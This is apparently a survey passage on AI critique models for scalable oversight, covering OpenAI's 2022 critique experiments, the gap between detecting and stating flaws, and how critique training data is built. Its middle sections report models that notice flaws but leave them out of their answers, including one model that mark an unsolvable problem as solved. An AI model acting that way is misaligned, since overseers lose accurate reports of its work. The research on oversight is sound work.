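The benefit of the critique itself is less certain. Refinement with a critique seemed to beat direct refinement, but only if the researchers generated several critiques and used the one with the highest helpfulness score, which takes more computation. When they spent a similar amount of computation on eight new summaries and kept the one with the best critiqueability score, the results were about as good. Keeping the best of eight direct refinements may have been better still. A model evidently doesn't always need a written critique to improve its work, but a human reviewer can't see what the model has picked up about a flaw unless the model writes it down.

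*RefineBench* (2025) makes the same distinction with newer models and 1,000 problems from 11 domains. The models could follow a good critique very well but often couldn't work out for themselves what needed fixing. Without guidance, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 31.3% and GPT-5 reached 29.1%, and repeated attempts to improve added 1.8 percentage points for Gemini. When the researchers supplied targeted feedback, the commercial models and the large open ones came close to a perfect score within five turns.

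### Limits of the 2022 experiment

Saunders and colleagues describe the experiment as using the model to make their labellers more careful. The reviewers came from the same pool of labellers who had written the training critiques. The model had learned what this group considers worth criticising, so readers with other standards might have accepted fewer of its suggestions. Even these labellers often disagreed about which of two critiques was better.

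The task was also easy. OpenAI acknowledged that people understand topic-based summaries well and need only about ten minutes to evaluate one. The critiques probably made reviewers more thorough rather than enabling them to judge something beyond their abilities. This fits with what Zhang and colleagues suggest, that people evaluating long texts form an overall impression because checking every statement is so demanding. A critique gives them a particular statement to check. Critiques could matter more on harder material, but reviewers would also find it harder to tell whether a critique was sound.

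Before settling on critique-writing, the researchers tried to help people choose the better of two summaries, the kind of judgement reward models usually learn from. The results appear only in an appendix. The researchers treated the combined verdict of five unassisted people as the right answer. Critiques written by people made a single reviewer significantly more accurate, but the model's critiques produced only small improvements within the noise. Reviewers did become faster. The researchers dropped the experiment because it needed too much labelling to detect an effect. The 2022 study therefore shows that critiques help people list flaws, but not that they lead to better preference data.

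### Later studies of people with AI help

In later studies, AI also helped people find errors faster. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan, 2024), reviewers needed 31 seconds per error instead of 71 when a program had already marked likely errors in a translation. The researchers found little automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions without checking them. Semnani and colleagues tested their Wikipedia system with eight experienced editors, who found 64.7% more contradictions per hour with its explanations than with search engines, chatbots or any other tools they chose. Although the effect is large, the sample is tiny, and because every article contained several known contradictions, the study could not show how editors would respond to warnings about an article with no contradictions.

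The results are worse when people have to decide whether a claim is true. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to check the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini. They focused on 280 sentences that their AI fact-checker was unsure about and judged correctly only 60.5% of the time. People working alone were right 69.3% of the time. Search results and quotations selected by the AI raised this to 73.3%. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped people when the AI was right, but made them significantly less accurate when it was wrong, and did not significantly improve their accuracy overall.

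A critique resembles the less successful kind of help, since it states that something is wrong instead of only presenting evidence. OpenAI's reviewers did not become less discriminating, plausibly because they had the passage in front of them and could check in the story whether Mike worked at a golf course. The fact-checkers had to search the internet, and they could avoid that work by accepting the AI's verdict. Jain and colleagues also deliberately chose sentences on which the AI was weak, so its advice would presumably have done less harm on a typical sample.

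The benefit didn't last once people had practiced. Their accuracy when working alone rose from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of sentences. On the difficult sentences, the AI's evidence no longer helped them, and showing its full reasoning with a verdict and a confidence score made them less accurate than they were without help.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, found no overall advantage from two simple forms of help. In one study, people researched GPT-4's long answers online, and half also received guidance from GPT-4 on how to check its claims. Both groups became more confident in the answers, even the wrong ones. In the other study, reading arguments for both possible answers made people more accurate when the model's own answer was wrong, but not overall. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that hearing both sides was better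 than hearing one. People judging claims about COVID-19 went from 63.2% to 70.1% accuracy after a debate between two AIs, but from 61.4% to 60.0% after a single AI argued for one side. OpenAI's reviewers saw only one side, the objections to the summary.

An experiment with reading tests is more encouraging. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025), Chinese annotators answered 34.4% of the questions in a difficult English exam correctly on their own. They reached 59.4% when they could compare two answers from a small AI model, and 67.2% when they also saw two of its critiques. Most of the improvement therefore came from seeing the AI's answers. The critiques alone were right 61.7% of the time, so people added something by evaluating them.

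Whether people accept bad suggestions also depends on whether they have to explain their decisions. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) gave students eight AI suggestions for revising their own proposals. Four were deliberately flawed, including one that cited invented references. Students who only had to accept or reject each suggestion adopted 65% of the flawed ones and 81% of the sound ones. Those who also had to write down their reasons adopted 41% of the flawed ones and 86% of the sound ones. OpenAI's reviewers could copy a critique with one click, so requiring them to give reasons might have filtered out some of the invalid critiques. It would not have caught them all, since many of the students' reasons were superficial.

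## Flaws a model detects but does not state

A critic can help a reviewer only with the flaws it states, so Saunders and colleagues compared how well their models detected flawed summaries with how well they explained the flaws. The models were better at detection, and the gap was about as large for the strongest model as for the weakest. OpenAI took this to mean that the models have knowledge of some problems that they "can't or don't articulate".

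If models detect flaws that they do not state, their critiques are less useful for oversight. A model may be able to write good answers but not always explain why a worse answer is worse. People who rely on its critiques would then sometimes reward the worse answer, and training would push the model towards answers that only look good.

### Three ways to get an answer

Writing an answer, detecting a flaw and describing a flaw are different tasks, so their success rates aren't directly comparable. Saunders and colleagues put them on one scale by measuring the quality of the answers that each ability leads to:

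- G, for generator, is the average quality of a single answer.
- D, for discriminator, is the average quality when the model writes two answers to the same question and the researchers keep the one with the better critiqueability score, meaning the one the model rates as less likely to contain a flaw.
- C, for critique, is the average quality when the model also writes a critique of each answer, a person judges how severe the flaws are, and the researchers keep the answer with the less severe flaw. An unhelpful critique counts as the least severe.

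The discriminator-critique gap is D minus C. Both answers respond to the same question, so a discriminator can't do well just by recognising which questions are hard.

Quality can be a rating, the share of flawless answers, or a win rate, which is how often the chosen answer beats an ordinary answer from the same model. Ties count as half a win. If answers are simply right or wrong, the win rate is:

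Win rate = (1 + accuracy − generator accuracy) / 2

Here "accuracy" is the share of chosen answers that are right. G's win rate is always 50%, since its accuracy is the generator accuracy.

Suppose a model's answers are good 60% of the time. If it writes two, both are good in 36% of cases, both are bad in 16%, and one of each occurs in 48%. The choice between them only matters in the last case. A discriminator that catches 80% of bad answers and never flags a good one identifies the bad answer in 80% of these mixed pairs. It has to guess in the other 20%, and half of its guesses are right, so it chooses correctly in 90% of mixed pairs. The accuracy for D, meaning how often the chosen answer is good, is 36% + 0.9 × 48% = 79.2%.

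A critic that states the flaw in only 50% of bad answers, also without false alarms, gives the right choice in 75% of mixed pairs. The accuracy for C is 36% + 0.75 × 48% = 72%. The gap is 7.2 points in accuracy, or 3.6 points in win rate (59.6% against 56%). In this example, the discriminator detects a flaw that the critic does not state in 30% of all bad answers, so even a small measured gap can mean many unstated flaws.

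### Results on summaries and simpler tasks

For summaries, people judged both the critiques and the chosen answers, so any kind of flaw they systematically overlooked would distort every measurement. Saunders and colleagues therefore added four tasks in which a program could check everything. In 3-SAT, the model has to make a logical formula true by setting each variable to true or false. The formula consists of clauses, each of which can be satisfied in three ways. RACE is a set of reading-comprehension questions.

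| Task | What a critique has to state | Gap (D − C) |
|---|---|---|
| Topic-based summary | A flaw in the summary | Positive |
| 3-SAT | A clause that is not satisfied | Positive |
| Adding two six-digit numbers | A wrong digit and its correct value | Negative |
| Answering several RACE questions | A wrongly answered question and its correct answer | Negative |
| Alphabetizing a list of words | A missing or extra word, or two neighbouring words in the wrong order | Negative |

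For example, if the model adds 505,579 and 900,050 and gets 1,505,629, the right critique is that the sixth digit from the right should be 4. The main results list only addition and RACE as having negative gaps, and an appendix adds alphabetizing.

For each of these four tasks, the researchers first trained a model on 100,000 questions with correct answers. They then had it answer questions and added to its training data 100,000 yes-or-no labels, half of them for wrong answers, and 50,000 critiques of the wrong answers. Each size of model therefore learned from its own mistakes, unlike the summary models. A program supplied all the labels and critiques.

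D and C were both better than G, except when a model couldn't do the task at all. On summaries, the gap between D and C was roughly constant across the five models, so critiques didn't catch up with detection as models got larger, though they may still have improved. On most of the four simpler tasks, the gap may have shrunk with scale, but on RACE it tended to grow. Saunders and colleagues concluded that the gap depends on the task and expected it to be harder to close on difficult, realistic tasks.

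### How critiques can beat detection

The gap can be negative, even though a model presumably has to detect a flaw before it can describe it, because C includes help from a checker and D does not. The model can suggest, with little confidence, that the answer to question 2 should be A, and the person or program checking the critique will reject the suggestion if it is wrong, whereas nobody rejects the discriminator's false alarms.

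In the example above, suppose the discriminator still catches 80% of bad answers but also flags 30% of good ones. It then chooses correctly in 75% of mixed pairs, as often as the critic, so the gap disappears. If it flags more than 30% of good answers, the gap becomes negative.

Saunders and colleagues see this as an advantage of keeping a person involved, though they expected it to matter less for larger models, which should easily learn which critiques people accept. They suspected that D would beat C on the simpler tasks if a model's helpfulness score replaced the check, but did not test this. They add that writing a critique may help a model judge an answer, as writing out the steps helps with a maths problem.

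For summaries, choosing the best of eight critiques by helpfulness score worked better than using a single critique, and showing a person all eight worked better still. Part of the gap therefore came from allowing the critic only one attempt. But even with eight critiques, C seemed to fall short of D.

### Knowledge or cues

A discriminator could predict that a summary is flawed without having found a specific flaw, although the phrase "know about" suggests that the model has found one and failed to mention it. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a discriminator might recognise which labeller wrote a summary from its style, and learn that some labellers make more mistakes than others. The summaries in the main comparison came from models, but those models had learned by imitating the labellers, so their summaries could plausibly resemble one labeller's work more than another's.

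Detection can also be easier because it doesn't require choosing a flaw. Suppose a summary contains five doubtful statements, each with an independent 20% chance of being wrong. The chance that at least one is wrong is about 67%, so a good discriminator should rate the summary as probably flawed. A critic that must object to one statement will be right only 20% of the time. This would produce a gap between detection and critique even if the model had no hidden knowledge, and it would also explain why extra attempts helped.

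Jan Leike, who worked on the OpenAI study, argued for the more worrying interpretation in the interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023). Fine-tuning can change every part of a model, so a discriminator should be able to use any relevant information the model contains. If a single neuron held the information, the number of examples needed to find it would grow only with the logarithm of the number of neurons, so a million neurons would require about 20 yes-or-no examples. Leike was clear that models don't work this way. His argument applies equally to superficial cues. If some part of the model responds to a labeller's style, fine-tuning can find that too, and will use it if it helps predict the labels.

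Filan raised a related objection, that a discriminator trained on human judgements might learn what seems wrong to people instead of what is wrong. Leike proposed having AI systems plant flaws in good answers, so that researchers know which version is worse and can check the reason. He conceded that even this would not strictly be ground truth.

Saunders and colleagues ran a similar test on OpenAI's pairs of honest and misleading summaries. Comparing the model's critiqueability scores identified the honest summary more often than comparing the helpfulness scores of its critiques, even when the researchers generated many critiques and used the highest score. Recognising the labeller would not have helped the model, since the same person wrote both summaries in each pair.

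This is some evidence against the style explanation, but it isn't decisive. A labeller may write differently when trying to mislead. For the two summaries about the Isle of Man Treasury, preferring the longer one would have been enough. The comparison also used helpfulness scores, which may favour nitpicks over serious flaws, instead of having a person judge the critiques.

Later work shows that cues of this kind are a practical problem. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict which of two stories Reddit users had preferred. About 65% of the preferred stories were also the longer ones. A judge trained on data with this imbalance usually picked the longer story and reached only 70% accuracy on a test set balanced for length, while the best judge trained on balanced data reached 78%. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) reports a similar risk for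 ratings of critiques. The model-written critiques in the collection were mostly weak and the researchers' own long ones were almost always strong, so a model could probably score well by recognising who wrote them.

Fein and colleagues also trained judges to write out reasons before choosing a story, which lowered accuracy to 72%. This looks like the gap that Saunders and colleagues found, but nobody checked whether the reasons were sound, so it doesn't measure C. Results also vary across benchmarks. Judges that output only a score did better overall in *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), and *RMGAP* (2026) found that they held up better on writing tasks. In *Beyond Correctness* (2025), however, score-only judges predicted people's preferences between pieces of writing only 52.7% of the time, against 81.8% for judges that reasoned in words. That benchmark removed differences in objective quality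 between the texts, which the score-only judges may have depended on.

### Looking inside the model

If models have knowledge they don't express, it might be visible in their activations, the intermediate numbers they calculate while processing a text. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues tested this in *Inside-Out* (2025) with about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a book or whom a person married. They trained a simple classifier to use a model's activations to tell right answers from wrong ones, and compared it with scores based on the model's output probabilities.

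For all three models, the classifier ranked answers better than the output-based scores did. The relative improvement averaged 40% and ranged from 14% for a Llama model to 57% for a Gemma model. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer first even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts. One output-based score was the probability of "True" when the researchers asked the model whether an answer was correct. This is close to an untrained critiqueability score, so a discriminator that relies on such a score may miss information that the model contains.

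*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) disputes that a model's internal signals track truth. It argues that they mostly show whether the model is recalling something it has learned. A wrong answer can come from the same kind of recall as a right one. On wrong answers of this kind, existing methods for detecting errors from a Llama model's internal signals scored between 0.48 and 0.69, where 0.5 is chance. These methods may therefore recognise an answer the model made up from nothing but miss one based on a false association.

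The closest evidence about unstated flaws comes from mathematics. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied models that write out their reasoning before answering. They inserted an arithmetic error, such as 3 + 4 = 6, into the reasoning and let the model continue. In one case the reasoning ended with an answer of $20, but the model then gave the correct answer, $18, without mentioning a mistake.

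On a set of grade-school problems, three models from the DeepSeek-R1 family silently recovered from errors in the reasoning in 55% to 78% of cases, and corrected them openly in fewer than 6%. A smaller Qwen model recovered silently in 20.1% of cases and openly in 42.7%. To test whether the models had memorised the answers, the researchers tried new, unpublished problems. They also hid the question, leaving only the corrupted reasoning, to test whether the models were ignoring that reasoning and solving the problem again. Silent recovery persisted in both tests.

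Phan and colleagues then looked for the source of this ability. For 1,000 problems, they recorded a model's activations while it wrote a correct final answer, once after faulty reasoning and once after correct reasoning. The average difference gives what they call a critique vector:

v = average of (activations after faulty reasoning − activations after correct reasoning)

Steering adds a multiple of this vector to a model's activations as it runs, which changes its behavior. The researchers asked models to find the wrong step in written solutions. On a benchmark of mathematical solutions, adding the vector raised the share of errors they located by about 5 percentage points, and subtracting it lowered the share. This is stronger evidence than a classifier can offer, because it shows that the vector affects error detection and isn't just correlated with it.

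It is less clear that the vector represents knowledge of particular errors. The words most closely associated with it include "Wait", "Nope" and "wrongly", so it may work partly by making a model more suspicious in general. Steering sometimes caused models to reject correct solutions, although the combined score for correct and incorrect solutions tended to rise.

The larger limitation is that silent recovery was far rarer when the models made their own mistakes. It occurred in at most 1.9% of ordinary problems. Most ordinary reasoning was correct to begin with, but even when it went wrong, no model recovered in more than about one in nine problems. A model that fixes a planted slip on an easy problem may fail to detect errors in its own reasoning on a hard one. Phan and colleagues also tested only mathematics and logic, so it is unknown whether a similar direction exists for flaws in a summary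 or a story.

### Flaws that the reasoning mentions and the answer omits

In other cases, the model writes the flaw down in its reasoning but leaves it out of its answer. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025) gave models questions with contradictory premises. Some reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, noticed the contradiction in their reasoning but gave an ordinary answer that did not mention it. *RPCBench* (2026) tested seven models on requests for recommendations that rest on a false premise. When the reasoning detected the problem, the final answer failed to identify it about 27% of the time.

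Newer models can report a flaw and still treat the task as solved. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) describes a beam problem in which a gauge reading contradicts the calculated result. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reported that it could not solve the problem. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 wrote that the reading was inconsistent with the stated model, but returned a solution and marked the problem as solved.

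These models could describe the flaw but did not report it. That seems easier to fix than an inability to describe the flaw, since developers could train the model to include its existing description in the answer. The 2022 critics wrote no reasoning before their critiques, so Saunders and colleagues could not tell whether a critic was unable to describe a flaw or had only failed to report it.

### Later measurements on text

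No published study appears to have repeated the full comparison of G, D and C on summaries, stories or encyclopedia articles. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison of G with D on short fiction. Two small Qwen models each wrote several stories for a prompt, compared them in pairs and chose the one that won most often. GPT-5.2 judged the chosen stories better than single attempts, even when there were only two to choose from. The advantage grew with the number of stories and was larger for the larger model. The models didn't have to say what was wrong with the stories they rejected, and GPT-5.2 may share some of their preferences.

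*DistressBench* (2026) found a similar pattern in replies to people in crisis. When researchers gave models a criterion that their own replies had failed to meet, only 4.1% of the failures were due to the model being unable to tell text that met the criterion from text that didn't. But the models often defended the omission. In about 39% of the cases where a reply had left out practical resources, for instance, the model's explanation endorsed leaving them out. A model can therefore recognize the better text when given the criterion, but still not consider what its own text lacks to be a flaw.

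## Where flawed texts and critiques for training come from

A critique model learns from flawed texts paired with critiques. The critiques must be true and specific, and each should quote the faulty words or name what is missing so that a reader can find the flaw. The training data also needs sound texts, because otherwise it has no examples where the correct output is no criticism.

Flawed texts and critiques suitable for training rarely exist ready-made. OpenAI paid people to write the critiques used to train its 2022 critic, and most later projects have looked for cheaper sources.

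### Getting flawed texts

Researchers commonly get flawed texts in four ways. The more certain they can be about what is wrong with a text, the less the flaw tends to resemble an ordinary mistake.

| Method | Cost per text | Certainty about the flaw | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample answers from a model | Very low | Low, since somebody still has to find the flaw, if there is one | High, if the critic will judge similar models |
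| Pay people to write misleading answers | High | High, since the writer knows the intended flaw | Mixed, since people may choose unusual or severe errors |
| Apply a rule, such as deleting a word | Almost nothing | Very high | Low |
| Ask a model to insert an error | Low | Moderate, since the model may fail or add other errors | Depends on the model and the instructions |

Most of the projects below sample from models, and sampling from several helps. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Critique With Multi-agent Feedback*, had eleven models answer 10,700 requests, then used a reward model to pick a weak, a middling and a strong answer to each. Critics trained on all three kinds of answer did better than critics trained on only one.

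In *CriticGen*, Du, Zuo and colleagues (2026) also sampled answers from models of different strengths, but some questions still had no answers at certain quality levels, so they asked GPT-5 to write the missing ones. GPT-5 then scored these answers in the same way as the rest, because an answer written to be worth two points out of five may not deserve that score.

### Critiques from people

Online forums are a free source of human critiques. In *Shepherd*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023) took critiques from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and from 16 Reddit forums such as AskHistorians and AskCulinary. They treated a post as the question, a comment on it as the answer, and a reply to that comment as the critique.

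Many replies are jokes or further questions, so the researchers looked for phrases such as "incorrect" and "beg to differ". They also collected replies that were followed by the author editing the answer, which is good evidence that the author accepted the point. A reply claiming that the answer was wrong had to have more votes than the answer. They kept at most one critique per post.

These filters are imperfect, since readers may vote for a confident mistake. They also let through some odd criticism. One training example tells the author of an answer about Internet Explorer "You are obviously wrong" and ends by asking someone to kill the browser, but it also makes a specific objection, that version 9 was supposed to support the feature in question.

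Wang and colleagues also paid a specialist firm $8 per example to write critiques of summaries and answers to reasoning problems. The annotators saw a correct answer next to the one they were judging, which made errors easier to find. After cleaning, 1,317 examples remained. In one of them, the annotator points out that a recipe for homemade clay calls for "baking power" when it should call for baking soda.

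The researchers trained Shepherd, a small LLaMA model, on about 8,000 examples from the two sources. They compared it with SelFee, which started from the same model but learned from 178,000 examples generated by ChatGPT. In human comparisons, Shepherd had a win rate of 59.7% against SelFee, even though SelFee's training data included some of the test questions, and 49.6% against ChatGPT. This suggests that good critiques can make up for a much smaller dataset, but the two datasets also covered different questions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of quality. The researchers also kept all the community data and added 100, 600 or 1,300 critiques written by people they hired. The critic improved as they added more, but that test had only 52 questions and used GPT-4 as the judge.

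Shepherd's critiques were very helpful more often than ChatGPT's, but Shepherd also misjudged more often whether an answer was correct. One answer said that frogs eat insects and that some species also eat fruit and nectar. Shepherd called it inaccurate and proposed a correction saying that some species are herbivores that mainly eat plants, which is further from the truth.

Human critiques can also be hard to learn from. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to compare two answers, write a critique and choose the better answer. They had 12,000 pairs of answers with human critiques and 48,000 pairs for which they used only a preference label. Imitating the human critiques raised the average score of a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on seven benchmarks from 63.1 to 65.2, but lowered that of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model from 62.9 to 61.4. Both models got worse on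 LitBench, the test of story preferences by Fein and colleagues. Perhaps the smaller model learned how people phrase critiques without learning to make the underlying judgements.

Li and colleagues got more out of the same critiques by extracting criteria from them. A teacher model turned each human critique into a checklist of key points. A second model learned to write such checklists for new pairs, including the 48,000 without critiques. A third compared the judging model's critique with the checklist and marked each point as matched, missing or incorrect. If m, u and e are the numbers of points with each mark, the critique's score is:

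Score = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A critique that matches three points, omits one and misstates one scores 6/9, or 0.67. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the judging model for choosing the answer people preferred, with a bonus based on this score. The averages rose to 69.2 for Qwen and 70.3 for Gemma, about three points higher than with reinforcement learning on the preferences alone.

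They also tested what the human critiques add by keeping the same 60,000 pairs and preferences and varying only whether none, 3,000, 6,000 or 12,000 of the pairs came with a human critique. With more human critiques, the model made better choices and wrote better critiques, and even a small number helped. Since nothing else in the data changed, the improvement must have come from the human critiques.

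### Critiques from a teacher model

A teacher model can write critiques for far less than $8 each. *Learning to Refine with Fine-Grained Natural Language Feedback* (Wadhwa, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 as a teacher for critics of summaries. Llama 2 wrote summaries of media interviews and other documents, and a small fact-checking model called MiniCheck flagged the sentences that the document didn't support. For each error, GPT-4 gave the faulty words, the reason they were wrong and a suggested fix. The researchers trained the critic only on the summaries with errors, which were about half of the 2,416 in the training set.

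When the critic is in use, MiniCheck still selects the sentences to critique. The researchers tested this setup on sentences in which people had found an error. The trained Llama 2 critic described the same error in 58% of cases, compared with 10% before training and 61% for GPT-4 in the same role. Training added little for the newer Llama 3, which reached 56% without it. The trained Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-4 all missed more than a third of the errors, probably because MiniCheck had not flagged them. GPT-4 reached 76% when it looked for errors itself.

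Wadhwa and colleagues also trained critics to work without MiniCheck. Half of the training sentences were sound, and for these the critic had to write "no error". On the test sentences, all of which contained an error, these critics wrote "no error" 99% of the time. So although a critic needs sound texts to learn from, simply mixing them in may stop it from reporting errors. One possible explanation for the result is that "no error" is always the same phrase, whereas critiques vary. If a model can't tell sound sentences from faulty ones, and half of its examples are sound, "no error" is more likely than any particular critique. With OpenAI's critic, developers could avoid this problem by using the critiqueability score or inserting the "Yes" themselves.

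Another experiment tested how much detail a critique needs. The researchers trained one critic to identify only the faulty words and another to also explain the error and suggest a fix. Llama 3 revised the interview summaries using their critiques. GPT-4's 1-to-5 rating of the summaries' factual consistency rose by 0.19 with the short critiques and by 0.39 with the full ones. Critiques from a version of Shepherd raised it by 0.09. Earlier critics such as Shepherd tended to point out missing details even when the prompt asked about factual errors, so critiques written for general use may be poor training data for a specific task.

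In this project, there were no human judgements to compare with GPT-4's critiques. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Model Factuality with Fine-grained Critique-based Evaluator*, instead started from public datasets in which people had labelled whether a document supports a claim, but which included no explanations. A large Llama 3 model wrote ten critiques of each claim, each with a verdict. The researchers kept the critiques whose verdicts matched the human label, and discarded the example if none did. They obtained critiques for 77.2% of the examples.

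In one example, the claim is that conservationists are calling for a national project to protect forests in Wales. The critique is specific, and a reader can quickly check it. According to the critique, the document mentions no such call, only the conservationists' view that commercial forests are bad for wildlife.

A critique can reach the correct verdict for the wrong reason. Ten attempts give a bad critique many chances to pass, since ten coin tosses would match a yes-or-no label at least once 99.9% of the time. The teacher clearly wasn't guessing at random, because it failed on nearly a quarter of the examples. The researchers checked 45 critiques by hand and found 43 accurate, but with a sample this small, the true error rate could still be above 10%.

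The student, FenCE, was a Llama 3 model about a ninth the size of its teacher. Xie and colleagues measured its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on supported claims and on unsupported ones. It scored 71.8% after training on the labels alone, 73.7% with the critiques, and 74.7% when the researchers also added documents from a search engine and other tools. Cleaner labels may have contributed as much as the critiques to the first improvement, because discarding examples that the teacher couldn't explain also removed some wrong labels, such as "factual" for claims that were only partly supported. Xie and colleagues suggest that removing these labels is why accuracy rose from 64.6% to 71.7% on a benchmark where over half of the claims are partly supported.

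### Critiques from several models

Lan and colleagues tried to remove the errors in a single teacher model's critiques by collecting critiques from four models. Each model critiqued the answers separately, because the researchers had found that models are easily influenced by one another's critiques. GPT-4 then sorted every point into one of seven quality categories, merged the accurate points and corrected or dropped the rest. They report that this produced 32,100 examples at about $0.29 each.

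After training on these critiques, a small InternLM model's score rose from 3.73 to 5.71 out of 10, as graded by GPT-4 with human-written critiques as a reference. The same model reached only 4.42 with UltraFeedback, a collection of GPT-4's critiques with more than eight times as many examples. This is only partly evidence that quality matters more than quantity, because the critiques in the smaller dataset are much longer and add up to more than twice as many tokens as UltraFeedback.

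Pooling the critiques probably explains little of the improvement. In a direct comparison, a model trained on the pooled critiques scored 5.17, and one trained on GPT-4's critiques alone scored 5.07. The preparation seems to have mattered more. Before the four models saw an answer, GPT-4 wrote a description of the task, a list of criteria and, except in maths and coding, a good answer for comparison. When the researchers left all this out of the training data, the score fell from 5.71 to 5.12. Improvements levelled off after about 12,000 examples.

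Du and colleagues built a far larger dataset of 1.2 million examples. For each answer, GPT-5 wrote a rubric, which is a list of things to check, each scored from 0 to 5. For every item, it then wrote a score, a reason, a suggested change and a revised answer. Each item is a separate example, so the dataset covers far fewer than 1.2 million answers. The researchers kept an example only if Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same score as GPT-5. This filter checks the reasons only indirectly, since the models can agree on a score for different reasons.

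Training made a Qwen model's critiques much more like GPT-5's. Their overlap in meaning rose from 0.64 to 0.76 for reasons and from 0.60 to 0.79 for suggestions. The trained model's scores also correlated more strongly with the reference scores than GPT-5's did (0.956 against 0.921). This doesn't mean that it judged better than GPT-5, because the reference scores were GPT-5's own, after filtering, and the Qwen model had trained on over a million examples of the same kind.

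The benefit for the answers was smaller. A second Qwen model improved 73.2% of answers after training, compared with 69.5% before, but a Ministral model twice its size improved 73.8% without any of this training. The written explanations seemed to help, since removing them from a third model's training data lowered the share of answers it improved from 73.5% to 60.5%. The questions were all reasoning problems, many of them mathematical, so the results may not apply to summaries or stories.

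### What a student inherits from its teacher

A student also learns to imitate its teacher's mistakes, but consistent mistakes do more damage than scattered ones. If a teacher makes unrelated mistakes in 5% of its critiques, the student sees many more correct critiques of similar flaws and will usually learn from those. But if the teacher always mistakes irony in a story for a contradiction, every example of irony teaches the student the same mistake.

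Checking one model against others works well only if they make different mistakes. Suppose three models each give the wrong yes-or-no verdict in 10% of cases, and researchers keep only the examples on which all three agree. If the mistakes are independent, all three are right in 72.9% of cases and all three are wrong in 0.1%, so about one in 700 of the remaining verdicts is wrong. If the models make exactly the same mistakes, they always agree, and 10% of the verdicts are still wrong. Real models are somewhere in between. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their critic may inherit biases and blind spots from its training data. Keeping only the examples on which models agree also removes the cases where a critic probably most needs practice.

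The same blind spots can distort evaluation. GPT-4 wrote some of Lan and colleagues' critiques, filtered all of them and graded the results, though the human-written references should have limited the problem. Wang and colleagues describe a case in which only Shepherd pointed out an error in an answer. GPT-4 missed the error too, so it gave Shepherd a low score and the other critics high ones.

A student can nevertheless do better than its teacher if the training data also contains information from another source. FenCE reached 74.7% balanced accuracy, compared with 72.6% for its much larger teacher. It did better because Xie and colleagues used the human labels to keep the teacher's correct verdicts and discard many of its wrong ones. FenCE still needed the teacher, since it scored only 71.8% when trained on the labels alone.

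Reference answers also add information, as they did for Shepherd's annotators and the four models in Lan and colleagues' project. They make it easier to write a true critique, but the student won't have them when it writes its own critiques. Lan and colleagues therefore trained the student to write the task description, the criteria and a reference answer before the critique. The student's reference answer may be wrong, but a reader can see what the critique is based on.

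In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues train critics with reinforcement learning, without a stronger teacher. A teacher's ability therefore doesn't limit the critic, but its developers need another way to tell good critiques from bad ones.

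## Critics for short stories

Most of the critics described so far learned from critiques that someone could check against a document or a correct answer. Short stories have no source document or correct answer. The rest of the story gives evidence for some flaws, but whether others count as flaws depends on the reader.

### What counts as a flaw

Contradictions are the easiest flaws to check. In *Finding Flawed Fictions*, Ahuja and colleagues focus on continuity errors, in which a story contradicts something it has already established. They also list other kinds of plot hole: out-of-character behaviour, impossible events, unresolved storylines and factual errors. *Titanic* contains a factual error when Jack mentions fishing at Lake Wissota, an artificial lake that didn't exist until five years after the ship sank.

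Even a clear contradiction may not matter much. In *Citizen Kane*, reporters try to find out what Kane meant by his last word, "Rosebud", although nobody was with him to hear it. Ahuja and colleagues list this plot hole as harmless, and as less serious than the question of why the wolf doesn't eat Little Red Riding Hood when they first meet.

A story can also tell events in a confusing order, leave out something the reader needs, or be badly written. Most readers will recognise such problems when someone points them out, though they may disagree about how bad they are. Finally, some choices, such as a slow opening, displease one reader and please another. Yang and Jin (2025), in *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?*, used language models to extract over 1,000 aspects that readers mentioned in reviews of 600 new novels, then sorted these into eight groups. Five concern the book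 itself, including its plot and characters, and three concern the reader's experience, such as whether the book was moving or met expectations.

### Matching passages with critiques

Researchers can collect whatever readers have criticised instead of defining a flaw themselves. In *Cut the CARP*, Matiana, Smith and colleagues (2021) gathered 1.3 million critiques of specific passages in more than 80,000 unpublished stories, from hosts who asked to remain anonymous. The collection is unusually rich in actual criticism, since only 32% of the critiques were positive, compared with 67% of the replies to stories in a Reddit dataset, and the negative critiques were on average twice as long as the positive ones.

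CARP, the model they trained on these pairs, consists of two encoders, which are networks that turn a text into a list of numbers called a vector. One encoder reads passages and the other reads critiques. In each training step, the model receives 2,048 pairs and has to work out which critique belongs to which passage. This is called contrastive learning. The loss for passage i is:

Loss = − log [exp(τ sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(τ sᵢⱼ)]

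Here sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity between the vectors of passage i and critique j, and τ is a multiplier that the model also learns. Suppose there are only three critiques, the right one has a similarity of 0.8, the others have 0.2 each, and τ is 4. The fraction is then 0.85, which is the probability the model gives to the right critique. A second term does the same for picking the right passage for each critique.

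A model could also match pairs by spotting shared words, without learning anything about criticism. To prevent this, the researchers replaced quotations of four or more words in the critiques with a placeholder, and names with generic ones. For each passage, the loss still treats the other 2,047 critiques as wrong, even though advice such as "Show, don't tell" fits many passages equally well.

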